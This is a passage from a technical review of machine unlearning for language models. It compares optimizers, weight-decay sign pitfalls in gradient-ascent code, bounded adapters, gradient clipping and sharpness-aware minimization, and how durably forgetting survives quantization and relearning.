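| Gradient difference, hybrid | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 48.5 → 38.2 |

Unlearning with NPO and Adam appears to work perfectly at first, but relearning brings the model almost to the level that the original model reaches after the same fine-tuning. Models unlearned with sign-based optimizers recover less of the forgotten knowledge. The model unlearned with the hybrid recovers none of it in either test, and before relearning it keeps slightly more of the knowledge it was meant to retain than the Adam model does.

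The zeroth-order results are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on forgotten material made these models worse at answering questions about it, but their scores on retained facts fell just as sharply. Their low scores after relearning may therefore be partly due to a general loss of question-answering ability.

The hybrid also did more general damage than its retained-facts score suggests. On HellaSwag, a four-option test of common sense where guessing would score about 25, the original model scored 50.0. After gradient difference, it scored 41.7 with Adam and 30.8 with the hybrid. After NPO, it scored 31.0 with Adam and 28.4 with the hybrid.

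On the BBC news articles, the results were less one-sided. Under NPO, the hybrid recited least after quantization, at 8.4 compared with 34.0 for Adam. Under gradient difference, signAdam recited least, at 11.8 compared with 19.0 for the hybrid and 26.2 for Adam. The hybrid's retained-facts score there was 29.2, against 46.0 for Adam. Across both datasets and both losses, signAdam recovered less than Adam in every quantization and relearning test, but it always started with less retained knowledge. The hybrid's forgetting also held up better than that of sharpness-aware minimization, a rival method for durable forgetting, in all eight comparisons.

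Lang and colleagues found a similar pattern on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. They used NPO and RMU, which scrambles a model's internal states on the texts it should forget. Zeroth-order training produced less forgetting at first but more resistance to relearning, and after enough relearning it outperformed even the hybrid. On the 10% TOFU task with NPO, the hybrid produced at least as much forgetting as Adam and more resistance to relearning.

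### Noise, separate basins or longer steps

Lang and colleagues attribute durability to noise tolerance. They suggest that sign-based optimizers denoise by rounding the update, which maps slightly perturbed weights to the same stored values. But signSGD rounds the update, not the weight. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, its possible weight values are $10^{-5}$ apart, much closer together than the 4-bit levels, so rounding the updates gives the weights no particular protection.

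The argument for zeroth-order methods is stronger. On average, their estimate is the gradient of a smoothed loss, which averages the original loss over small random changes to the weights. Training on it should favour solutions that survive such changes. Lang and colleagues tested this idea more directly by also minimizing a smoothed loss with ordinary gradients. On the books, the model trained using gradient difference with smoothing recited almost nothing after quantization, scoring 0.6 compared with 60.5 for Adam. On the news articles, however, it scored 25.9 compared with Adam's 26.2, and smoothing barely helped against relearning on the books.

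They also propose that zeroth-order training reaches a different basin, a separate low region of the loss. To test this, they moved in a straight line from one unlearned model's weights to another's and checked whether the scores stayed steady. They did between Adam and the sign-based optimizers, but not between Adam and the zeroth-order method. This is modest evidence for separate basins, because the Adam and zeroth-order models already have different recitation scores on the books, 0 and 20.7, so the score has to change between them. The sign-based models were also more durable than Adam's while apparently sharing its basin, so durability does not require a separate one.

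A simpler explanation is that the durable runs moved the weights further. For Adam and the sign-based optimizers, Lang and colleagues searched learning rates from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ and trained for one epoch on the books. For the zeroth-order method and the hybrid, they searched from $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ and ran up to 1,000 steps. The hybrid could therefore take as many as 500 Adam steps at up to five times the highest rate in the plain Adam runs. Larger learning rates improved resistance to quantization in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

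Step length could also explain part of signAdam's advantage. When gradients are mostly noise, Adam's typical step at $\beta_1=0.9$ is about 0.23 times the learning rate, while signAdam still moves every weight by the full learning rate. The experiments lack an Adam run that moves the weights as far as the hybrid does, so they support the durability well but not the claim that cruder gradients cause it.

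### Matrix-based optimizers on TOFU

Choi and colleagues instead measured how closely each optimizer can bring a model to one retrained without the forget set. They paired AdamW, Sophia, Muon, SOAP and KLShampoo, another matrix-based optimizer, with three losses and ran ten epochs with three random seeds. Their aggregate score is the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility. Retrained models scored between 0.70 and 0.74.

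On Llama-3.2-3B with a 10% TOFU forget set, gradient difference scored 0.38 with AdamW, 0.50 with Muon, 0.58 with Sophia and 0.61 with SOAP. Under NPO, all five optimizers scored 0.72 or 0.73. The choice of optimizer mattered more here under gradient difference, whose loss is unbounded, but results on the other tasks do not support this as a general pattern for unbounded losses.

| Model and share to forget | Steps | Gradient difference, AdamW | Gradient difference, SOAP | NPO, AdamW | NPO, SOAP |
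|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 10% | 250 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 3B, 5% | 125 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 3B, 1% | 25 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 1B, 10% | 125 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1B, 5% | 63 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 1B, 1% | 13 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

Replacing AdamW with SOAP raises the average score over the six tasks by 0.08 under gradient difference and 0.09 under NPO. Under NPO, the gain is almost zero with 10% to forget and grows as the forget set shrinks and the run gets shorter. On the 1B model with 5% to forget, Sophia and all three matrix-based optimizers score 0.66 or 0.67, so AdamW is the outlier.

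Speed accounts for much of this. When Choi and colleagues gave AdamW and Sophia extra training time, NPO reached similar scores with all the optimizers. The learning rates may also have hurt AdamW's results. On the 1B model, the search selected $3\times10^{-5}$ for NPO with AdamW at 10%, but $10^{-5}$ at 5%, where the run has half as many steps. It is unclear why the search selected the lower rate at 5%, since it covered both.

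Under gradient difference, the benefit looks more like stability. The 0.38 reflects a failure to forget, because utility was 0.63 but the forgetting score was only 0.25. The selected learning rate was $5\times10^{-6}$, and the next rate in the search was double that. Choi and colleagues also varied the rate on the 5% task and found that with AdamW and Sophia, the loss diverged soon after the rate passed its best value. The matrix-based optimizers worked over a wider range, even when the range was measured relative to each optimizer's best rate. Gradient difference with AdamW collapsed when training was extended. Choi and colleagues did not extend the SOAP runs, so SOAP may only postpone the collapse.

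SOAP and AdamW also differed in more than matrix structure. SOAP used decay rates of 0.95 for both of its inner Adam averages, while AdamW used 0.9 and 0.999. Over 250 steps, AdamW's settings allow steps of up to 3.4 times the learning rate, while SOAP's allow about one times the learning rate in each rotated coordinate. AdamW with $\beta_2=0.95$ would have been a useful control.

Choi and colleagues isolated the effect of evening out the singular values by raising each one in the momentum matrix to a power between 1, which leaves it unchanged, and 0, which gives Muon's direction. They rescaled every step to the same overall size. Utility rose as the power fell, most of all under gradient difference. It also rose in ordinary training on retained data, so the benefit is not specific to ascent. They plotted only utility, so lower powers may also have weakened the intended forgetting.

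### Should weak directions grow or disappear?

*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) drops the weakest singular directions, 30% of them by default, whereas Muon would amplify them. Bai and colleagues worry that a direction can look weak because the forget and retain gradients nearly cancel there. If the forget gradient has strength 1 along a direction and the retain gradient has strength 0.9 the opposite way, the combined gradient has strength 0.1. Amplifying this remainder helps forgetting but damages retained knowledge. Bai and colleagues prove that when the combined gradient is small compared with its two parts, those parts must point in largely opposite directions.

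Their measured gains are small. On TOFU, dropping the weak directions improved the average of utility and forgetting by 0.0125 across six comparisons, but lowered it in one. These tests trained models towards uncertainty or "I don't know" answers instead of using ascent. The proof shows a real risk for Muon, but Choi and colleagues' results suggest that its benefits can outweigh the harm. Neither group compared the two methods directly.

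### Simpler or more structured

The results from Lang and colleagues seem to favour simpler optimizers, and those from Choi and colleagues more structured ones, but the two studies differ in what they measured and tested. Lang and colleagues mainly measured how well unlearning survived quantization and relearning, and did not test Muon or SOAP. Choi and colleagues mainly measured how closely the unlearned model matched a retrained one, and did not test sign-based optimizers, zeroth-order methods or quantization. Muon also fits both the simpler and the more structured group, since it uses the structure of the gradient matrix but discards the singular values, much as signSGD discards the size of each gradient entry.

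Both studies tested relearning. Choi and colleagues took models that had unlearned 10% of TOFU and fine-tuned them on a tenth of the forgotten data. For all three losses, forgotten answers were harder to extract from models unlearned with SOAP than from those unlearned with AdamW, so durable forgetting does not require a crude optimizer. Choi and colleagues suggest that a larger shift in the model's internal states takes more fine-tuning to undo. This fits the idea that how far the model moves matters more than how simple the optimizer is.

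The optimizer originally used to train the model may also matter. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that models forget less when full fine-tuning uses the same optimizer as pretraining. Switching optimizers for unlearning could therefore put retained knowledge at risk, but the experiments involved only ordinary fine-tuning.

For most runs, AdamW with a careful learning-rate search is a sensible start, especially with NPO and enough steps. SOAP is worth trying when gradient difference is unstable or the run must be short. But on the 3B model with 10% to forget, it raised the time for gradient difference from 9 to 18 minutes and peak memory from 15 to 37 GiB. If the forgetting has to survive quantization or later fine-tuning, the hybrid is promising, but it should first be compared with a longer Adam run at a higher learning rate. Both should be tested for general ability as well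 as retained facts, because the hybrid's most durable results came from models that had lost much of their common-sense ability.

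## Setting weight decay and limits on the weights

Plain gradient ascent has no stopping point under any optimizer, so it needs a separate limit. Weight decay pulls the weights back while ascent pushes them outwards, but at the usual settings the pull is thousands of times weaker than the push. In some code, a sign error makes weight decay push the weights outwards too.

### Four ways to code ascent

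SGD with weight decay $\lambda$ adds $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient $g$ before taking a step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(g + \lambda\theta) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta g.$$

The factor $1-\eta\lambda$ shrinks the weights. A programmer can change this rule to gradient ascent on a loss $L$ by negating the loss, setting PyTorch's `maximize` flag, using a negative learning rate, or negating a loss that already includes a penalty on large weights. All four methods add $\eta\nabla L$ to the weights, but their effects on the decay differ.

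| Code | Update under SGD | Effect of decay |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize $-L$ | $(1-\eta\lambda)\theta + \eta\nabla L$ | Shrinks weights |
| `maximize=True`, current PyTorch | $(1-\eta\lambda)\theta + \eta\nabla L$ | Shrinks weights |
| `maximize=True`, older PyTorch | $(1+\eta\lambda)\theta + \eta\nabla L$ | Grows weights |
| Learning rate $-\eta$ | $(1+\eta\lambda)\theta + \eta\nabla L$ | Grows weights |
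| Minimize $-\left(L+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2\right)$ | $(1+\eta\lambda)\theta + \eta\nabla L$ | Grows weights |

The flag's effect on weight decay depends on when the optimizer flips the sign. According to the documentation page for PyTorch's *SGD*, the optimizer flips the gradient first and then adds $\lambda\theta$, so decay still shrinks the weights. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, decay is a separate step that the flag doesn't affect. An older version of PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.sgd* added $\lambda\theta$ first and then reversed the whole step, including the decay. A later version flips the gradient first, but the algorithm printed in its documentation still has the old order, so for old versions only the code is a reliable guide.

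PyTorch's SGD rejects a negative learning rate only when the optimizer is created, so code that changes the rate later can get around the check, as can a hand-written training loop. With AdamW, a negative rate also reverses weight decay, because the decay step multiplies by the learning rate.

Gradient difference can hide a similar mistake. Suppose one function computes the loss for any batch and always adds a penalty $P$. Subtracting $\alpha$ times the forget loss from the retain loss then gives

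$$(L_r + P) - \alpha\,(L_f + P) = L_r - \alpha L_f + (1-\alpha)P.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the penalty cancels, and above 1 it rewards large weights.

Negating the loss is the safest choice, and a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Gradient Ascent and Gradient Modification/Modifying Optimizer instead of Grad_weight* recommends it as the simplest. It works with any optimizer, including those without a `maximize` flag. Combining it with the flag would flip the sign twice and train the model on the data it should forget. A proposal from the developers of Cooper, a library for constrained optimization, warns that flipping gradients by hand is error-prone. Their code flipped the gradients just before the optimizer step to avoid flipping them twice.

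Two quick tests catch most of these errors. First, the forget loss should rise after a few small steps. Second, if every gradient is set to zero, one step with a large weight decay should shrink the weights. The gradients must be actual zeros, because PyTorch skips weights whose gradient is missing.

### How much decay shrinks the weights

After $T$ steps, decay alone multiplies each weight by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$. The first row below has the settings that Zhang and colleagues used when plain ascent collapsed on TOFU.

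| Learning rate | Decay | Steps | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.01 | 60 | 0.0006% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 5% |

The last row is typical of image classifiers trained with SGD. A sign error there would make the weights 5% larger instead of 5% smaller, which is enough to affect a comparison. In a language model at $10^{-5}$, the same error would be barely noticeable.

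Rounding can remove even the small effect that remains. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a decay of 0.01, each step shrinks a weight by one part in ten million, which is close to the smallest change a 32-bit number can represent. A 16-bit weight rounds back to its old value, so decay does nothing unless the optimizer keeps a 32-bit copy.

The balance between decay and ascent follows from the general update in *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025),

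$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,x_t - \eta u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the optimizer's rescaled gradient. If Adam keeps pushing a weight in one direction with steps of one learning rate, $u_t$ has size 1. The weight stops moving when $\lambda|x| = 1$, which for a decay of 0.01 means $|x| = 100$. A typical weight in a large language model is closer to 0.02. At that size, the push is 5,000 times as strong as the decay.

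The learning rate cancels out of the balance point, so lowering the learning rate doesn't help. A balance at 0.02 would need a decay of 50. But decay also shrinks weights that the forget loss barely affects, and at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a decay of 50 would shrink them by 39% in 1,000 steps. Decay strong enough to stop the ascent would therefore destroy much of the model.

These figures assume that decay is separate from the gradient, as in AdamW. If the penalty is part of the loss and the optimizer is plain Adam, decay can have a far larger effect. For a weight of 0.02 and a decay of 0.01, the penalty's gradient is 0.0002, while a loss gradient of norm 1 spread evenly over seven billion weights is only about 0.000012 per weight. The penalty then dominates, and Adam rescales it to nearly a full step. The weight would shrink by roughly 40% in 1,000 steps instead of 0.01%. If the penalty's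 sign were reversed, the weight would grow by more than half.

### Decay towards zero, or towards the original model

With full fine-tuning, weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. A model with all weights at zero contains no learned information, so decay moves the weights towards neither the original model nor a retrained one.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) change the destination. They leave the original matrix $W_0$ frozen and train two thin matrices:

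$$W = W_0 + AB^\top.$$

Decay shrinks both $A$ and $B$, which pulls $W$ back towards $W_0$. Their product shrinks about twice as fast as either factor, but at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and a decay of 0.01, it would lose only 0.2% in 1,000 steps. Stronger decay would undo the forgetting along with the damage, because $W_0$ still encodes the forget set.

A penalty on distance from the starting weights $\theta_0$ gives full fine-tuning the same destination. Applied as a separate step, like AdamW's decay, it is

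$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\mu\,(\theta - \theta_0).$$

When Adam takes full-length steps, a weight now settles at a distance of $1/\mu$ from where it started, so $\mu = 1{,}000$ limits the movement to 0.001. Unlike strong weight decay, this method does not change weights that the updates have not moved, since they are already at their starting values. In a 60-step run at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, it would reduce the largest movement from 0.0006 to about 0.00045. It requires storing a copy of the starting weights, which takes 14 GB for seven billion weights at 16 bits.

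A distance penalty is harder to tune with plain gradient steps, because the ascent gradient grows as the model forgets. In the one-logit model, starting from a probability of 99%, a penalty on the logit's movement keeps the probability above 97% if $\mu$ is more than about 0.027. Just below that value, the probability falls to less than $10^{-14}$. No setting stops it at 10%. Adam keeps the ascent steps roughly the same size, so a separate penalty can stop the run at a chosen distance. Someone still has to choose that distance, and the penalty applies equally to harmless and harmful movements.

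### When ascent makes weights or gradients grow

Garg and colleagues proved their growth results for a feed-forward network trained by pure ascent on cross-entropy. They begin with the largest gap between a wrong option's logit and the correct one's, $m = \max_{j\ne y}(z_j - z_y)$. With $C$ options, the loss satisfies

$$m \le L \le \log(1 + Ce^{m}),$$

so the loss can go to infinity only if $m$ does. Chen and colleagues, for example, saw the loss of Llama-2-7B rise by about 105 under plain ascent. That model has 32,000 possible tokens, and $\log 32{,}000$ is about 10, so on average some wrong token's logit must have been about 95 higher than the correct one's.

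The logits $z$ are the product of the last weight matrix $W_L$ and the activations $a$ that reach it, so $\lVert z\rVert \le \lVert W_L\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert$. If the logits go to infinity while the activations stay bounded, $W_L$ must grow without limit. If the activations are unbounded, the gradient for $W_L$ becomes arbitrarily large at some steps, because its norm is the product of the norms of the activations and the logit gradient, and ascent keeps the logit gradient away from zero.

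A further theorem extends the growth to gradients in earlier layers. It assumes that

- the loss goes to infinity while the last activations stay bounded,
- the layers in between do not completely block any direction of the gradient,
- a fixed share of the logit gradient lies along the direction that $W_L$ amplifies most.

The proof also requires that the layers in between pass on at least some fixed fraction of the gradient throughout training, and that the activations entering the earlier layer do not shrink to zero. Both assumptions are plausible for a normal network, but they do not follow from the stated conditions.

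These results all assume that the loss goes to infinity, so they do not show whether a particular run will diverge, or how quickly. A transformer normalizes its last hidden state, so if the output matrix and the final normalization are frozen, as in many adapter setups, the logits are bounded and the loss cannot go to infinity. The bound may still be far above any useful value.

Garg and colleagues observed this growth in practice when they trained adapters on Phi-1.5 for 1,000 steps of gradient difference, with 10% of TOFU as the forget set. In the feed-forward layers, the gradient norm reached about $10^5$, and the weight norms grew to 280 times their initial values. Descent on retained data throughout training did not prevent the growth.

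Garg and colleagues leave open whether an explicit penalty on the weights could keep gradient ascent from diverging. A simple calculation suggests that this depends on the architecture. Suppose the forget loss grows with the product of $k$ weights, each of size $s$, as it can in a chain of $k$ layers without normalization. The loss then grows like $s^k$ and the penalty like $s^2$. With one layer, the penalty eventually outgrows the loss, so the objective has a maximum. With two, the outcome depends on the penalty's strength, and with three or more, the loss outgrows the penalty. LoRA multiplies two matrices, so a weak penalty on $A$ and $B$ may not be enough even if everything else is frozen.

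### Bounded adapters

Instead of adding a penalty, Garg and colleagues limited how much an adapter can change a weight. They apply a bounded function $\phi$ to every entry of the low-rank product:

$$W = W_0 + \phi(AB^\top), \qquad \phi(x) = \tanh(x) \;\text{ or }\; \sin(100x).$$

The method applies $\phi$ only in the feed-forward layers, where the growth was worst, so no weight in those layers can change by more than 1. It applies $\phi$ to the adapter because applying it directly to the pretrained weights would overwrite the knowledge stored in them.

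A limit of 1 is loose, though, because it is 50 times the size of a typical weight. The tanh version behaves almost like ordinary LoRA until the product becomes large. In the sine version, $\sin(100x)$ is about $100x$ near zero, so under Adam the weights initially move about 100 times as fast as with tanh at the same learning rate. Once an entry of $AB^\top$ passes 0.016, the sine starts to decrease. Any difference between the sine and tanh results could therefore come from the shape of the bound or the speed of training.

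The main control was ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and has no upper limit. Garg and colleagues also tried clipping the weights to the range −1.5 to 1.5. They tested each version on TOFU with Phi-1.5, on TDEC (a test of whether a model reveals its training data) with GPT-Neo-1.3B, and on the MUSE news articles with Llama-2-7B. Lower scores are better for extraction and recitation, and higher scores are better in the other columns.

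| Adapter | TOFU forget quality | TOFU utility | TDEC extraction | TDEC reasoning | MUSE recitation | MUSE retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.00005 | 0.02 | 12.4 | 38.1 | 41.2 | 8.3 |
| Weight clipping | 0.018 | 0.35 | 2.1 | 41.2 | 8.5 | 22.1 |
| Sigmoid | 0.025 | 0.47 | 1.2 | 45.0 | 5.0 | 28.0 |
| Tanh | 0.024 | 0.48 | 0.8 | 46.7 | 3.2 | 31.4 |
| Sine | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.3 | 52.1 | 0.8 | 42.1 |

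ReLU did worst in every column, which fits the theory but doesn't show that the lack of a bound was the cause, because ReLU also prevents the adapter from decreasing any weight. Ordinary LoRA is unbounded too, yet it kept a TOFU utility of 0.28 under gradient difference, compared with 0.02 for ReLU. Gradient norms support the theory better. They stayed between 10 and 100 with sine and levelled off between $10^3$ and $10^4$ with tanh, but passed $10^5$ with ordinary LoRA.

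The forget quality of 0.94 is hard to trust. The paper also reports a mean of 0.72 over five runs with the same settings, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so 0.94 is very unlikely to be a typical run. The figures for tanh also differ, from 0.34 in one comparison to 0.024 in another. For Llama-3.1-70B, forget quality is between 0.85 and 0.92 in the text but between 0.42 and 0.48 in the results table.

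A more basic problem is that the sine model's near-perfect forget quality does not fit its average truth ratio. The forget-quality test compares the truth ratios (the probabilities of wrong answers relative to right ones) of the unlearned and retrained models. On the forget set, the retrained model averaged 0.63, while the sine model averaged 0.48, the same as before unlearning. Three other methods averaged 0.49 and had forget quality below $10^{-11}$, as expected with such a difference. The sine model's TOFU forgetting result therefore needs replication before anyone relies on it.

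The perplexity results on TDEC are more convincing because the benefit is large and consistent across three model sizes. Lower perplexity is better. The last column shows the inverted hinge loss method with the adapter initialization of Cha and colleagues.

| Model | Before unlearning | Ordinary LoRA | Sine adapter | Inverted hinge method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M | 17.8 | 129.4 | 22.3 | 24.0 |
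| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 11.5 | 31.8 | 12.1 | 14.7 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 10.4 | 61.1 | 16.1 | 16.0 |

The sine adapter prevented most of the damage that ordinary LoRA did under gradient difference, and extraction was below 2% for all three methods. Bounding the loss worked about as well as bounding the adapter. On TOFU, ordinary LoRA also reached a forget quality of 0.79 and utility of 0.52 when the forget loss pushed predictions towards equal probability for every token.

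On MUSE, the sine model's answers to questions about the forgotten articles scored only 5.2 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 33.1 for a retrained model. It also lost some of the knowledge it was meant to keep, scoring 42.1 against the retrained model's 55.0. The adapter prevents runaway growth, but it does not make training stop at a sensible point.

Bounded adapters also take more computation than ordinary LoRA. The optimizer still trains only the two thin matrices, but the model has to form their full product before applying the sine. For a feed-forward matrix in a 7-billion-weight Llama model, this product has about 45 million entries. Garg and colleagues report about 12 minutes per TOFU epoch for Llama-2-7B.

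### What gradient clipping bounds

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold $c$:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\right).$$

If the gradient norm is clipped at $c$, no plain SGD step can be longer than $\eta c$. Near a minimum, ascent would otherwise move the weights away exponentially, and clipping makes that growth linear. The total distance can still reach $\eta cT$ after $T$ steps, or ten times that with momentum of 0.9. Clipping doesn't limit the weights or the loss, and it doesn't change the direction of the step. Under Adam, it doesn't reliably limit the step length.

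Clipping can also weaken the protection from a retain term. Suppose the forget gradient has norm 100, the retain gradient has norm 1, and the code clips their sum to norm 1. Clipping shrinks both gradients' contributions to an SGD step about a hundredfold. Their proportions stay the same, but the retain term now repairs damage very slowly. Clipping each gradient to norm 1 before adding them would limit the forget gradient and leave the retain gradient unchanged. This also changes the balance between the two losses, so the weight on forgetting may need retuning.

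Training code normally clips the gradients before calling the optimizer, which then applies weight decay. Clipping therefore doesn't affect the decay unless the loss includes it as a penalty term.

A hard limit on the weights needs a different operation. After each step, the code can measure the distance from the starting weights and scale the change back if it exceeds a radius $r$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta_0 + (\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\min\left(1, \frac{r}{\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert}\right).$$

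This limits how far the weights can move in total, whatever the optimizer or run length. Ascent can still damage the model within the radius $r$, so $r$ needs tuning against retained performance.

### One ascent step that provably works

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025) proved in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that a single ascent step of the right size can remove a training example almost exactly, so ascent need not do harm from the first step.

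Their proof uses a known result about networks trained for a long time on two classes. The weights approach a sum of contributions from the training examples,

$$\theta \approx \sum_i a_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta N(x_i),$$

where $N(x_i)$ is the network's output, $y_i$ is the label (1 or −1) and $a_i \ge 0$ measures how much example $i$ contributes. The loss gradient for an example points along its own term in the sum. One ascent step can therefore subtract that term, provided the learning rate is $a_i$ divided by the slope of the loss at that example.

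The simplest case is a linear model whose inputs have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another. Suppose each example has $yN(x) = 1$, which the logistic loss treats as a 73% probability for the correct label. One ascent step with a learning rate of about 3.7 lowers that probability to 50% for the forgotten example. This is the right amount, because the other inputs carry no information about the example and a model that had never seen it would also give 50%. A second step at the same learning rate lowers the probability to 13%, so the model now confidently predicts the wrong label.

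The weights follow the same pattern. The weight along the forgotten input goes from 1 to 0 and then to −1.9. The correct step shrinks the weights, and they grow only after the model passes the right answer. The theorem is therefore compatible with Garg and colleagues' results on weight growth, which concern ascent that continues without limit.

Melamed and colleagues allow inputs that are only nearly at right angles to each other. They prove that the weights of an unlearned linear model point in almost the same direction as those of the retrained model. For a two-layer network, they prove that the unlearned network is close to a solution that training on the remaining data could approach. There may be many such solutions, so the unlearned network may not match a particular retrained one. They also prove that it still classifies new data well when the data come from two overlapping random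 clusters.

The theorem for two-layer networks requires that

- training has already brought the network close to the sum above,
- only the first layer's weights are trainable,
- the squared length of every input is between 0.9 and 1.1,
- the inner product of any two inputs is at most $0.01/(4mn)$ in size, for $m$ examples and $n$ neurons.

The last condition is extremely strict. For ten examples and ten neurons, the limit is 0.000025. Inner products of random inputs in $d$ dimensions are typically about $1/\sqrt d$, so random data would need more than a billion dimensions to meet it. The paper's experiment used ten points in 1,000 dimensions, where typical inner products are about 0.03, so it falls outside the theorem's conditions. Unlearning still got worse as the step size moved away from the predicted value.

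The result extends to several examples at once if each has its own step size. Ordinary batch training uses one learning rate for all examples, so it would remove some too weakly and others too strongly. Text in a real forget set also shares words, grammar and facts with the retained text, so it falls far short of the near-orthogonality the proof needs.

### Weight decay remains almost untested

No experiment seems to have varied weight decay alone under gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues used a decay of 0.01 in their TOFU runs, which did not prevent collapse, but they had no matching run without decay. The bounded-adapter experiments changed the form of the weights, not the decay setting.

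A useful test would run the same ascent with no decay, ordinary decay, very strong decay and a penalty on distance from the starting weights. It should compare the models at both equal forgetting and equal distance from the start, because anything that slows the ascent looks protective if it simply makes the model forget less. For now, it makes sense to leave decay at 0 or 0.01 in short language-model runs and focus on tuning the loss, learning rate and stopping point. In image models with learning rates near 0.1, decay is worth testing separately, after checking that its sign is right.

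## Using a sharpness penalty

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) takes its gradient at a nearby point where the loss is worse. Under gradient ascent, "worse" can mean either higher or lower, depending on where the code flips the sign. One version of SAM favors forgetting that small changes to the weights cannot easily undo, while the other favors forgetting that such changes undo quickly.

### SAM with a negated loss

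Let $L$ be the ordinary loss on the forget set and $g$ its gradient. Ascent on $L$ is the same as minimizing $-L$. SAM's inner step moves a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss it is minimizing, and raising $-L$ means lowering $L$. So the inner step takes the model a short way back towards remembering, and SAM computes the ascent gradient there:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla L\left(\theta - \rho\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right).$$

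This version tries to raise the lowest forget loss in the neighbourhood, which guards against the easiest way back to the forgotten material.

If the code computes the inner step from the original loss instead, the minus sign inside the brackets becomes a plus. SAM then evaluates the gradient at a point where the forget loss is even higher, which reverses the preference.

It is easy to get the sign of SAM's inner step wrong under gradient ascent. A typical SAM wrapper computes the inner step from the stored gradient, then passes the second gradient, taken at the perturbed weights, to a base optimizer such as SGD. Negating the loss reverses both steps, which is correct. Setting the base optimizer's `maximize` flag reverses only the second step, because the sign flips after the inner step. Training raises the forget loss in both cases, but the error can be detected by measuring the forget loss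 at the perturbed weights, where it should be lower than at the current weights.

For small $\rho$, a first-order expansion shows what each version prefers:

$$L\left(\theta \mp \rho\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right) \approx L(\theta) \mp \rho\lVert g\rVert.$$

SAM penalizes large gradients with the minus sign and rewards them with the plus sign. Suppose two models both have a forget loss of 5, with gradient norms of 1 and 20, and $\rho = 0.1$. Their lowest nearby losses are about 4.9 and 3, so the minus sign gives the flatter model the higher score. Their highest nearby losses are about 5.1 and 7, so the plus sign gives the sharper model the higher score.

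### A slower start, but no bound

In the one-logit model, the gradient grows as the answer's probability falls, so a penalty on its size opposes ascent at first. If SAM's inner step raises the logit by one, the ascent gradient is $1/(1+e^{z+1})$ instead of $1/(1+e^z)$. Going from a probability of 99% to 50% then takes 271 time units instead of 103, but going from 50% to 1% takes only 7.3 instead of 5.6. After that, the gradient approaches 1, as it does without SAM. The penalty levels off while the forget loss keeps rising, so SAM doesn't give ascent a stopping point.

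With SAM, a bounded forget loss can even keep changing the model for longer. SAM's inner step has length $\rho$ however small the gradient is, and it moves to a point where the forgotten answer is more likely. NPO gives a more likely answer a larger weight. If the answer is already very unlikely and the inner step raises its log-probability by 10, the weight grows by a factor of $e^{10b}$, or 2.7 when $b = 0.1$. SAM may therefore make NPO forget more deeply, regardless of any effect on flatness.

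### One inner step for two losses

Gradient difference adds a further problem when SAM takes a single inner step for a mixed batch. With retain weight $\alpha$, retain gradient $g_r$ and forget gradient $g_f$, that step follows

$$d = \alpha g_r - (1-\alpha)g_f.$$

To first order, the forget loss changes in proportion to

$$g_f\cdot d = \alpha\, g_f\cdot g_r - (1-\alpha)\lVert g_f\rVert^2.$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.99$ and the two gradients have the same norm. The forget loss then rises along the inner step whenever their cosine similarity exceeds about 0.01. SAM's inner step is meant to move towards remembering, but here the retain gradient turns it towards more forgetting. If the forget gradient later becomes 100 times as large as the retain gradient, the inner step lowers the forget loss instead, so the same settings can have opposite effects at different stages of a run.

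Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* by taking an inner step only for the forget loss and computing the retain gradient at the unperturbed weights. This requires three gradient computations per step instead of two.

### Noise memorization in a two-layer network

Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, analysed the shared inner step in a simplified image classifier. One patch of each image holds a signal that depends only on the label, and the other patches hold random noise specific to that image. The network has a trainable layer of filters, a ReLU that turns negative values into zero, and a fixed output layer. It can classify a training image by its signal, which also works on new images, or by memorizing its noise, which doesn't.

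In ordinary training, SAM suppresses this memorization. Let $w$ be a filter for the image's own class, $\xi$ the image's noise and $\delta$ the inner step. Noise can train the filter only if $w\cdot\xi$ is positive, because otherwise the ReLU blocks the gradient. The inner step moves the filter in the opposite direction to what it has learned from the image. With a suitable radius, $(w+\delta)\cdot\xi$ becomes negative, so the noise no longer trains that filter.

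According to Tang and Khanna's lemma, SAM's protection against fitting noise holds for retained images under gradient difference but fails for forgotten ones. A forgotten image enters the batch loss with the opposite sign, so the inner step increases the filter's response to the image's noise. The filter therefore stays active, and SAM fits the noise in forgotten images about as strongly as SGD does.

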